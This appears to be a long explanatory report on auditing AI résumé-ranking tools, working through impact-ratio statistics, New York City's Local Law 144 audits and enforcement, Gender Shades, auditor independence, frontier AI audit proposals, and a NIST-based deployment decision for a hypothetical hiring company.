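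During mapping, the auditors begin a *failure modes and effects analysis*, a method from safety engineering. They list how each part could fail, what would happen as a result and what might prevent it. One entry for the ranker might read: "The extractor reads straight across two columns and mixes up employers and dates, so a qualified applicant ranks 6,000th. Recruiters should catch this when they recheck unusual layouts." The auditors use the list to decide what to test first.

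The paper advises against yes-or-no questions in checklists. A vendor can answer "Did you test for bias?" with a single word, but "Describe how you tested for bias" requires an answer that somebody can check. When a document is missing, the auditors may ask the developer to write it or may reconstruct it themselves, but they should record that it did not exist when people made the original decisions.

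The risk chart from the testing stage rates each risk high, mid or low by combining its likelihood and severity. It has the same weakness as the risk matrix that put the ranker's two faults in the wrong order. The hiring company would do better to record how many people each fault affects.

In the reflection stage, auditors and engineers write the repair plan together. The *design history file*, an idea from the medical device industry, collects the documents from every stage so that somebody can later reconstruct who decided what, and why. The summary report is a much shorter version of that file.

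The paper recommends this procedure largely by analogy with aviation, medical devices and finance. Commercial airlines have about one accident for every two million flights, but they also have strict regulators and outside investigators. The worked examples are invented, so they illustrate the procedure without showing that it prevents harm. The paper warns that auditing is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", but it allows a lighter version, which would suit a company with one compliance manager.

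### Calculating the impact ratio

The outside auditor runs last year's 10,000 applications through the ranker. The head of recruitment has asked whether a shortlist of 2,700 would treat the two groups more equally than the planned 1,000, so the auditor tests both lengths.

On the longer list, the ranker selects 1,800 of the 6,000 applicants in group A, or 30%, and 900 of the 4,000 in group B, or 22.5%. The impact ratio is

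0.225 ÷ 0.30 = 0.75

If the ranker had selected both groups at the same rate, group B would have had 1,080 places, which is 180 more.

The auditor then checks whether chance could explain the gap. Across both groups, the ranker selected 27% of applicants. The test statistic is

z = (0.30 − 0.225) ÷ √(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/6,000 + 1/4,000)) ≈ 8.3

If the ranker had no underlying tendency to select one group more often, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 in only about one audit in 20. A value as extreme as 8.3 would occur in less than one audit in a trillion, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

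The auditor should report both z and the impact ratio, because a high z does not mean that a gap is large. With this many applicants, selection rates of 30% and 28% would also give a significant result (z of about 2.2), although the impact ratio would be 0.93.

This test also compares the ranker with perfect equality and not with the company's tolerance of 0.80. For that comparison, the auditor needs a confidence interval for the ratio itself. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

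√((1 − 0.225)/900 + (1 − 0.30)/1,800) ≈ 0.035

which gives a 95% interval of about 0.70 to 0.80. The auditor can be almost certain that the ranker favours group A, but only fairly confident that the underlying ratio is below 0.80. The ranker has not met the tolerance on either reading.

The result also depends on where the auditor draws the line.

| People above the line | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
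|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5,000 | 3,060 (51%) | 1,940 (48.5%) | 0.95 |
| Top 2,700 | 1,800 (30%) | 900 (22.5%) | 0.75 |
| Top 1,000 | 667 (11.1%) | 333 (8.3%) | 0.75 |

Only a much longer shortlist would solve the head of recruitment's problem. The top row matters because New York City's audits of tools that score candidates use the median as the cut-off. CIO Dive reports that the auditor must find the median score for the whole sample and then calculate each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group above the median. A vendor could publish a ratio of 0.95 on this basis, and the hiring company would still get 0.75 at its own cut-off. The company should ask for the ratio at the cut-off it plans to use.

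### Small groups

Suppose group B includes 40 people from one ethnic minority, and the ranker puts seven of them on the longer list. Their selection rate is 17.5%, and the ratio of that rate to group A's is 0.58, which looks much worse than 0.75.

But the Wilson interval for seven out of 40 runs from about 8.7% to 32%. If the auditor holds group A's rate at 30%, which is reasonable because that rate comes from 6,000 people, the ratio could range from about 0.29 to 1.07. From these data, the auditor cannot tell whether the ranker selects these applicants at less than a third of group A's rate or slightly more often than group A. If the ranker had picked three more of the 40, the ratio would have been 0.83.

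More data would help, but if the rate stayed at 17.5%, the auditor would need about 170 people, or just over four years of applicants, to rule out a ratio of 0.80. The vendor will probably have replaced version 3.2 by then.

Small groups can also distort other groups' results, because Local Law 144 compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. According to Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules*, the auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If a group of 30 people had 15 on the shortlist, its rate would be 50%, and a few chance selections would have lowered group A's ratio from 1.00 to 0.60.

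The city partly addressed this after employers, law firms, developers of hiring tools and advocacy groups commented on its draft. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) lets an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. With 10,000 applicants, the threshold is 200 people, so the auditor could leave out the group of 40. National Law Review adds that the published summary must still justify the omission and give the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate. A reader could therefore calculate the 0.58, but would need to know that a figure based on 40 people is weak evidence.

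The summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or ethnicity was unknown. If 4,000 of the 10,000 applicants had left those questions blank, the ratios would describe only the other 6,000, who might not be typical.

For a very small group, the auditor can submit pairs of résumés that differ only in a detail associated with the group, such as membership of a cultural society. The auditor can make as many pairs as the budget allows without waiting for applicants. Because the pairs test only the details the auditor thought to change, they can supplement the records of real applicants but not replace them.

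### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law. Under the rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact is then supposed to validate it by showing that it relates to the job.

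The 0.8 threshold is a convention, so a ranker does not become fair when its ratio rises from 0.79 to 0.81. Under the guidelines, smaller gaps can still matter, and larger ones may not if they are based on too few people.

Local Law 144 requires the auditor to calculate the impact ratio but sets no pass mark, and the auditor does not have to check whether the tool relates to the job.

The guidelines may not last. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, concludes that they are unconstitutional. It objects mainly that they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, which pushes employers to consider race to avoid being sued. It cites New Haven's fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme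 Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination.

The opinion does not have the force of law, and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises that employers can still face claims over unequal results. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns that employers should not take the opinion as permission to stop monitoring their selection tools. The government has nevertheless begun to act on it. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the federal personnel office dropped the Uniform Guidelines from its own rules on 31 July. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. According to National Law Review, the EEOC projects that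 the final rule will be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027.

None of this changes the city's law. The hiring company can keep 0.80 as its tolerance, but it should record the figure as its own choice so that the tolerance still applies if the guidelines lapse.

### What the ratio cannot show

An impact ratio does not measure whether the applicants in the two groups were equally qualified. The auditor's result on the longer list, 1,800 people from group A and 900 from group B, could arise in two different situations. For simplicity, suppose that everyone the ranker selected was qualified.

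| | Qualified in group A | Qualified in group B | Qualified people selected from A | Qualified people selected from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups differ in qualifications | 2,400 of 6,000 (40%) | 1,200 of 4,000 (30%) | 75% | 75% |
| Groups are equally qualified | 2,400 of 6,000 (40%) | 1,600 of 4,000 (40%) | 75% | 56% |

The ratio is 0.75 in both rows. In the top row, a qualified person has the same chance in either group. In the bottom row, a qualified person from group B has a much worse chance, and the company would turn away good applicants for no reason.

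The top row also shows that two measures of fairness can conflict. To select both groups at the same rate, the company would have to select 1,620 people from group A and 1,080 from group B. It would then select 90% of the qualified people in group B but only 67.5% of those in group A.

The Office of Legal Counsel has a point, because an employer that cared only about reaching 0.80 could get there by passing over better applicants. US law also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, so the company cannot add points for group B. These are reasons to investigate a low ratio before acting on it, but the company still needs to calculate the ratio to know whether there is anything to investigate.

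To tell the two situations apart, the company can draw 400 applicants at random from each group, including people the ranker rejected. Two recruiters judge each résumé without seeing its rank, which takes 80 hours. The auditor then compares how often the ranker selected qualified people from each group. The comparison still relies on the written requirements being sensible. If the company demands ten years of unbroken employment for a job that doesn't need it, the recruiters will mark capable parents and carers as unqualified, and the ranker will look fairer than it is.

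The ratio also doesn't measure how well anyone does the job, so a lottery would score well on it. To find out whether the ranker predicts performance, the company would have to compare the ranks of the people it hires with how well they later do the job.

### What the report must contain

A buyer can learn almost nothing from the statement "The ranker passed an independent bias audit in May." Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditors had and what methods they used. Readers also need to know the system version and audit dates, the criteria, who chose and paid the auditor, where the data came from, the counts behind each percentage, and what the auditor could not test. The report should also mention any request for access that the vendor refused.

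Different readers need different amounts of detail. Mökander and colleagues propose giving managers a full account of a developer's weaknesses, which usually stays private, and publishing at least a summary of application audits. For Local Law 144, Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* lists what employers must publish: the date of the audit, the date they began using the tool, the source of the data with an explanation, and the numbers, rates and ratios for each category. An employer could publish this without revealing that its own cut-off differs from the one in the audit.

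The hiring company's auditor begins the report like this:

> This audit covers version 3.2 of the résumé ranker, used with a shortlist of 1,000. The hiring company chose and paid us, and we have no other business with it or the vendor. We ran last year's 10,000 applications through the complete system, using the original files. We saw the ranks, the extracted text and the vendor's own test results. The vendor gave us a summary of its training data but refused to show us the records. The ranker selected 667 of 6,000 applicants in group A and 333 of 4,000 in group B. The impact ratio is therefore 0.75 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.85), which does not meet the criterion of at least 0.80. Chance does not plausibly explain the gap, but we do not know whether the groups were equally qualified. The planned use also does not meet the criterion of staying within the vendor's stated purpose, because the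 vendor describes the ranker as a way to decide which résumés to read first and the company plans to leave 9,000 unread. We did not test how the ranker treats applicants with disabilities, because the company holds no data on them. Before the company decides whether to use the ranker, recruiters should judge a random sample from each group without seeing the ranks.

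## What audits have found and where audit regimes have failed

The hiring company's auditor reported a low impact ratio before the ranker had rejected any real applicants, so the company can still act on the result. Real audits have a mixed record. One of the best known led three companies to improve their products within months. The first law to require bias audits of commercial software has produced few public audits, and nobody can tell whether it has reduced discrimination.

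### Gender Shades

In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classified faces as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs contained few women and even fewer people with darker skin, so the researchers built their own from portraits of politicians, 45% of them women and 46% of them darker-skinned. They found large gaps in error rates between lighter- and darker-skinned men and women. They sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018.

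All three companies released new versions within about seven months. In August 2018, researchers repeated the test and added two companies. The table shows the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
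| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that naming companies leads them to improve. Nobody had tested Kairos and Amazon in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The improvements also concerned only one task. When NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019, it found that they wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

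IBM repeated the audit and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, whereas the outside researchers found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. A buyer reading a company's reply to an audit should check whether the company used the auditor's method.

The companies had not hired Buolamwini and Gebru, who needed no permission because they used the products as any software developer could. Each company could also see how its rivals had done. An outsider would find it harder to audit a résumé ranker this way, since it usually runs inside an employer's hiring system.

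### What New York employers published

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on employers to commission and publish audits of their own hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for these audits and the notices that should accompany them. In autumn 2023, they searched the websites and job-board profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

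The other 253 employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in an employer's decisions. Each employer judges that for itself. If only the 14 employers that published audits used covered tools, compliance was 100%, but if 140 employers used them, it was 10%. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that publishes no audit is complying, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

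An employer that has not published an audit might be waiting for an auditor, have hidden a bad result, or never have heard of the law. Two employers could use the same ranker in much the same way, but only one might publish an audit because the other describes the ranking as a minor factor. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but applicants have no way to check this.

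The sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. In a longer search, which took hundreds of hours over about 18 months, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found audits for only roughly 2% of the 500 largest US companies (*Auditing the Audits*).

Employers also seem more likely to publish good results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people working under the law for *Auditing Work* (2024). Wright and colleagues report that auditors among them thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

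Those are impressions from people who sell audits, but employers do have a reason to hide bad results. At $1,500 a day, a year without a published audit could cost $547,500, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more.

### What the audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits that 11 auditors had carried out by November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to, because one audit can contain 20 or more ratios. If each of 20 ratios independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 56% of audits would contain at least one ratio that low.

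The larger problem is missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants, and in several the auditor did not know it for most applicants. Suppose a tool selects 10% of the most selected group and 90 of the 1,000 applicants known to belong to another group, or 9%. The impact ratio for the second group is 0.90. If another 200 applicants belonged to that group but did not state it, and the tool rejected them all, the group's true rate would be 90 out of 1,200, or 7.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75. If the tool selected all 200, the ratio would be about 2.4.

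On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure would be 28%. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the first assumption is unlikely, but even the second leaves many reassuring results in doubt.

The city allows an employer with too few records to use test data instead of data from real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores do not differ between groups on average, so such an audit provides no information about the tool.

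Pooling data from several jobs or employers can hide disparities within each one, a different problem that *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) raises about the city's guidance. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. A tool selects 50 men and 30 women for the first job, and 30 men and 50 women for the second. The impact ratio is 0.60 for each job but 1.00 when the two are pooled.

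### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

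The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has testified that it received few complaints and takes an "education-first approach". The low number means little if most callers cannot get through and applicants often don't know that software ranked them.

The department also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither check could have caught an employer that had published nothing.

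Timko and Schmidt say that the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. The resource limits may be real, but the lack of evidence is a weak reason, because a department that waits for complaints will not find much evidence. Timko and Schmidt expect enforcement to become more structured, but their firm sells these audits and would benefit if employers believed that prediction.

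New York City's oversight of its own AI has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that this oversight relies on agencies to disclose which AI tools they use.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Employers usually choose and pay their own auditors, and many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed had audited companies they already worked with. Some employers had used another of their own departments for the audit, on the grounds that it counted as independent. Two interviewees earned more from advising companies than from auditing them, which gave them another reason not to upset a client.

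Two interviewees pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Another argued that working closely with clients had improved their data and therefore the audit. Both points are reasonable. One solution would be to let a firm advise a company or audit it, but not both.

Groves and colleagues recommend professional standards for auditors and an oversight board like the one for US accounting firms. ISO/IEC 42006, a standard published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It should help buyers judge an ISO certificate, but it covers audits of management systems, so a certifier that meets it may have no experience of testing a résumé ranker for bias. The client also still chooses and pays the certifier.

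The evidence for changing who pays auditors is better, although it comes from pollution control. Wright and colleagues cite a 2013 study of an experiment in India that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and spot-checked their work. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show the effect of the payment method alone. A city could try something similar by charging employers a fee and assigning each one an auditor from an approved list.

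### Narrow scope and poor access

People who knew how the law was drafted told Groves and colleagues that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition of the tools it covers. Wright and colleagues would extend the definition to any system that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. This would cover some fairly harmless uses, such as a ranking that only determines which résumés recruiters read first, but employers could no longer escape the law by redescribing their hiring process.

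Connecticut's new law defines hiring tools broadly but requires employers to notify applicants instead of commissioning bias audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts may still consider evidence of bias testing in a discrimination case, which gives employers some reason to test.

Even when the New York law clearly applies, the auditor may struggle to get the data, because the vendor often holds the records while the legal duty falls on the employer. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the vendor was "our only adversarial or third party". Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were men. Some auditors guessed race or sex from names, which the city's rules prohibit.

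Groves and colleagues suggest placing audit duties on vendors too. New York City could not easily do this because many vendors are based elsewhere, but a state or national government could.

They also want legal protection for auditors who collect data without a company's permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes some unauthorised access a crime, and auditors can't always tell what counts as unauthorised. Gender Shades shows what outsiders can achieve when they can test a product. But legal protection would not give auditors an employer's applicant records, so it would help audits of public websites more than audits of résumé rankers.

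### Missing standards and scattered reports

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that somebody acting in bad faith could easily pick records that would give "stellar results". Requiring auditors to use every application from a fixed period would prevent this.

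Auditors even calculated impact ratios differently. Under the city's rules no ratio should exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of audits, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

The reports are also hard to find, and some employers and auditors erased earlier results by posting the new audit at the same web address as the old one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the enforcing agency run a public register with every audit in a standard format. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) adds that public knowledge of how to audit well is harder to build when auditors don't have to publish their reports.

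Researchers spent hundreds of hours searching, which is good evidence that a register would save time. A register alone would not solve null compliance, because an employer could still decide that the law did not apply and file nothing. The city could require every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants to file either an audit or its reasons for not needing one. An employer might lie, but investigators could then check its false statement.

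### No duty to act on the findings

JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, under the city's guidance, employers do not have to act on the results of a bias audit. Wright and colleagues suggest that the law could set a minimum impact ratio, though they accept that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary. A minimum would force employers to respond to the worst results, but it would also give them a reason to pool data or change the cut-off until the ratio looked better. Those tactics would be less effective if employers had to investigate a low ratio and publish an explanation, though a regulator would need to read the explanations.

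Another option is to protect employers from lawsuits based on audits they publish. More of them would then publish bad results, but rejected applicants would lose evidence they might need in court. Limiting the protection to employers that fix the problem by a deadline might be a fair compromise.

### Audits of frontier developers

Only a few developers make the most advanced AI models, and they announce their products, so a missing audit is easier to notice than in New York. Getting enough access to audit the models is harder. Casper and colleagues found that in early 2024 outside auditors could do little more than query them.

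*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving auditors much deeper access, including to confidential information. They would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from AAL-1, which involves an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, which requires continuous checks designed to work even if somebody tries to deceive the auditors.

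The levels would help a buyer understand what "independently audited" means. An auditor who tests a model for three weeks before release might do a good job but could not vouch for an update two months later, whereas an auditor with continuous access could check the update too.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) led this work. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank that aims to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". According to The Decoder, it has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. These donors may know better than anyone what auditors should look for, but AVERI will have to show that it can criticise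 their employers.

The Decoder notes that business customers and insurers could demand audits even without laws such as the one in Illinois. Insurers seem more promising because an insurer that has to pay for an accident needs to know how likely one is, while a customer may only want a certificate for its files.

Critics often object that there are too few qualified auditors. Gerchick and colleagues found only 11 in New York, where the required calculations are fairly simple. A frontier audit needs people who can test a model for dangerous abilities, inspect the developer's security and judge whether its safeguards work. Many of the people with these skills already work for the developers.

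The shortage of auditors is a reason to begin with the riskiest models and the lower assurance levels. Auditing ten developers with a team of 15 each would take 150 people, which seems achievable, although continuous audits would need more. Requiring deep audits before there are enough qualified auditors could repeat New York's mistakes, with developers hiring whoever is available to check whatever is easiest to measure. Governments could train more auditors or lend their own specialists. They would also have to decide how soon auditors may take a job with a developer they have audited. A long waiting period would protect auditors' independence but deter some of the best candidates.

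## Turning cards and audits into a decision and keeping it current

The hiring company now has the vendor's model card, its own supplement, recruiters' judgements of a sample, and an audit that found an impact ratio of 0.75. The chief operating officer still has to decide whether to use the ranker. The AI RMF helps because its outcomes show which questions the evidence answers and which nobody has looked at.

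### Matching evidence to outcomes

| Evidence | Outcomes it supports | What the hiring company still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Map 1.1 (purpose and setting); Map 3.3 (scope) | The vendor's agreement to a cut-off |
| Known limits | Map 2.2 (knowledge limits and human oversight); Measure 2.5 (how far the results apply) | Anything about applicants with disabilities |
| Test data and metrics | Measure 2.1 (records of tests); Measure 2.3 (performance in realistic conditions) | Vendor tests on the files that applicants upload |
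| Results by group | Measure 2.11 (fairness and bias) | The reason for the gap between groups A and B |
| Independent audit | Measure 1.3 (regular outside or internal review) | A date for the next audit |

A document may support only one of the two outcomes in a table row. The vendor's record of its plain-text test is evidence for Measure 2.1 but poor evidence for Measure 2.3, because real applicants upload files. An assessor should therefore record which result supports each outcome, rather than just writing "see model card".

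The table covers eight of the 72 subcategories. A fuller card or a broader audit could help with some of the others, such as security and privacy, but the company has to supply these itself:

- **Executive responsibility (Govern 2.3).** The chief operating officer has to accept the risk.
- **Retirement (Govern 1.7).** Somebody has to plan how the company will stop using the ranker.
- **Risk tolerance (Map 1.5).** The company set its limits before the tests.
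- **Alternatives without AI (Manage 2.1).** Recruiters could read every résumé.
- **A way to switch the system off (Manage 2.4).** The compliance manager can suspend it.
- **Complaints and appeals (Measure 3.3).** Rejected applicants need somebody to write to.
- **Telling people about errors (Manage 4.3).** The company has to decide who will contact applicants after a failure.

An auditor can report that no executive has accepted responsibility for a system, but can't accept it on the company's behalf.

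### Ranking the risks

Under Manage 1.2, an organisation decides which risks to treat first according to their impact, their likelihood and its resources. NIST suggests in its Playbook prioritising physical safety, legal liability, compliance with regulations, and harm to individuals, groups or society.

The chief operating officer is considering the longer shortlist of 2,700 because it leaves 7,300 applications unread instead of 9,000. Recruiters judged a new random sample of 200 from this list and again found 160 qualified, or 80%. The company keeps its tolerances of 0.80 and 75% for the longer list and records that decision.

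Of its three risks, the company puts unequal selection first, because it is the only one that clearly breaches a tolerance and it could lead to a lawsuit. It may also be cheaper to fix than the problem of unqualified people on the shortlist. The gap between the groups might come from a single fault, whereas making the ranker better at recognising good applicants could require a new model. Ranking the risks by the number of people affected would put unqualified people first, since they take about 540 places. Group B loses 180 places to unequal selection, and missed rechecks affect at most 15 more people a year.

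### Avoiding, reducing, transferring and accepting risk

NIST lists four possible responses to a risk under Manage 1.3.

| Response | Example in the hiring case | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Do not use the ranker for driving jobs | The faults of whatever method the company uses instead |
| Reduce | Have recruiters recheck unusual layouts | The five applicants a year they miss |
| Transfer | Buy insurance against discrimination claims | The harm to applicants, who still lose their chance |
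| Accept | Go ahead knowing that some shortlisted people are unqualified | All of the accepted risk |

Transferring a risk is the response most likely to mislead a manager. Insurance may pay the company's legal bill, but a rejected applicant still won't get an interview. The insurance may also cover less than the company expects, so NIST advises organisations to review their insurance policies, warranties and contracts. In Colorado, a contract usually can't shift the company's liability for discrimination to the vendor.

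NIST counts both accepted and transferred risks as residual risk. That seems right, because otherwise a company could remove a risk from its register by insuring against it.

Under Manage 1.4, an organisation documents the residual risks to those who acquire the system from it and to end users. Read literally, this excludes the applicants, who have the most to lose in the hiring case. The company should document the risks to them too, because NIST's definition of harm covers them.

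### Finding the cause of the low ratio

The auditor recommended checking whether the two groups were equally qualified. Recruiters judge 400 randomly chosen applicants from each group without seeing their ranks, and find 160 qualified people in each. The ranker shortlisted 96 of those 160 from group A (60%) but only 72 from group B (45%). The groups are therefore about equally qualified, but the ranker turns away qualified applicants from group B more often.

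The recruiters then look at the qualified people the ranker rejected. Of the 88 from group B, 51 had been out of work for at least a year at some point, compared with 17 of the 64 from group A. The vendor confirms that one feature of its scoring rewards unbroken employment, which the company's office jobs don't require.

The vendor retrains the scoring model without that feature and calls the result version 3.3. The auditor runs last year's applications through the new version with the same cut-off score.

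| | Version 3.2 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 1,800 of 6,000 (30%) | 1,740 of 6,000 (29%) |
| Selected from group B | 900 of 4,000 (22.5%) | 1,000 of 4,000 (25%) |
| Impact ratio (95% interval) | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.80) | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Shortlist | 2,700 | 2,740 |
| Estimated share qualified | 80% | 78% |
| Estimated unqualified people on the shortlist | 540 | 603 |

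Version 3.3 meets the 0.80 tolerance even at the lower end of the interval, but Group B still gets 96 fewer places than it would at equal selection rates.

The change also seems to make the shortlist worse. About 63 more unqualified people and about 23 fewer qualified people reach it. Recruiters can read the 63 additional résumés in about three hours, but the extra work is greater if the company interviews everybody on the list.

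These last two figures could easily be wrong, because each percentage comes from 200 résumés, far too few to confirm a drop of two points. The true change could be anything from a fall of about ten points to a rise of about six. Judging only the people who appear on one list but not the other would give a more precise figure for last year's pool.

More urgently, the company has not yet shown that version 3.3 meets its tolerance of 75%, because the interval around the version's 78% result runs from about 72% to 83%.

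The change should not fall under the US ban on adjusting scores by race or sex, because it applies to everyone in the same way. The company should record that unbroken employment is irrelevant to these jobs, because that is a better reason for the change than wanting to raise the ratio.

### The options

The chief operating officer has five realistic choices. Reading times assume three minutes per résumé.

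| Option | Impact ratio | Reading time a year | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not buy the ranker | Unknown for the recruiters | 500 hours | No saving, and tired recruiters make mistakes too |
| Version 3.2, 2,700 people | 0.75 | 135 hours | Breaches the tolerance |
| Version 3.2, 5,000 people | 0.95 | 250 hours | Keeps a known fault |
| Version 3.3, 2,740 people | 0.86 | 137 hours | The company has not yet shown that 75% are qualified |
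| Version 3.3, but recruiters read everybody in ranked order | Does not apply, as nobody goes unread | 500 hours | No saving |

Executives can use a paper like this more easily than a list of model metrics. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) introduces draft guidance on describing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks and decide where to spend money.

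Lowering the tolerance to 0.75 is missing from the table because the only reason to do it would be that version 3.2 scored 0.75.

Not buying the ranker is a serious option. Version 3.3 would save about 363 hours a year, roughly a fifth of a full-time job, and testing has already taken up much of the first year's saving. The longer list under version 3.2 is also a serious option, but qualified people with gaps in their employment would still rank too low, and nobody would read applications ranked below 5,000th.

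The chief operating officer chooses version 3.3 with the cut-off, provided the company first tests a larger sample. With 1,600 résumés, a ranker whose true share is 78% would pass the stricter rule about four times in five. This test takes 160 hours, nearly half of the first year's saving. The sample must be new, not an extension of the old 200.

### The signed decision

> *Decision on the résumé ranker, version 3.3*
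>
> I approve this version for ranking applicants to office jobs, at the cut-off that the auditor tested. I do not approve it for other jobs, pay or promotion.
>
> We will not use it on applicants until:
>
> - recruiters have judged 1,600 résumés from its shortlist, and the lower end of the 95% interval is at least 75%
> - the vendor has stated in its card that it supports this cut-off, and has agreed to give us 30 days' notice of any change
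> - we have published the audit summary and notified candidates wherever the law requires it
> - applicants can ask for a recruiter to read their résumé, whatever its rank.
>
> I accept that group B will get about 96 fewer places a year than at equal selection rates, that about 600 people on the shortlist will be unqualified, and that recruiters will miss about five résumés that the software misreads. We do not know how the ranker treats applicants with disabilities.
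>
> The compliance manager may suspend the ranker at any time. This approval ends after 12 months unless I renew it.
>
> *Signed: the chief operating officer*

The compliance manager signs a separate statement that the figures match the test records. This later shows whether a mistake lay in the evidence or the judgement. The head of recruitment signs to confirm that recruiters have time to meet the conditions.

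The right to ask for a human reading partly addresses the gap on disability. In its guidance on Govern, NIST warns that design problems affecting people with disabilities can create legal risks in employment. If 5% of the 7,260 people below the cut-off asked for a reading, recruiters would spend about 18 hours a year on these requests. But applicants can use this right only if the company tells them about it in a form they can read.

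A conditional approval works only if somebody checks the conditions before the start date, so the compliance manager has to confirm each one in writing.

### Monitoring the system in use

Manage 4.1 calls for an organisation to monitor a system after deployment, under a plan that covers user feedback, appeals, incidents and changes. In 2025 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on such monitoring and reviewed the literature. The resulting report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), groups monitoring into six categories.

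| Category | What the hiring company could watch |
|---|---|
| Functionality | The impact ratio and the share of the shortlist that is qualified |
| Operations | How many files the extractor cannot read |
| Human factors | How often recruiters recheck planted résumés with unusual layouts |
| Security | Files that contain hidden text |
| Compliance | Whether every candidate received the required notice |
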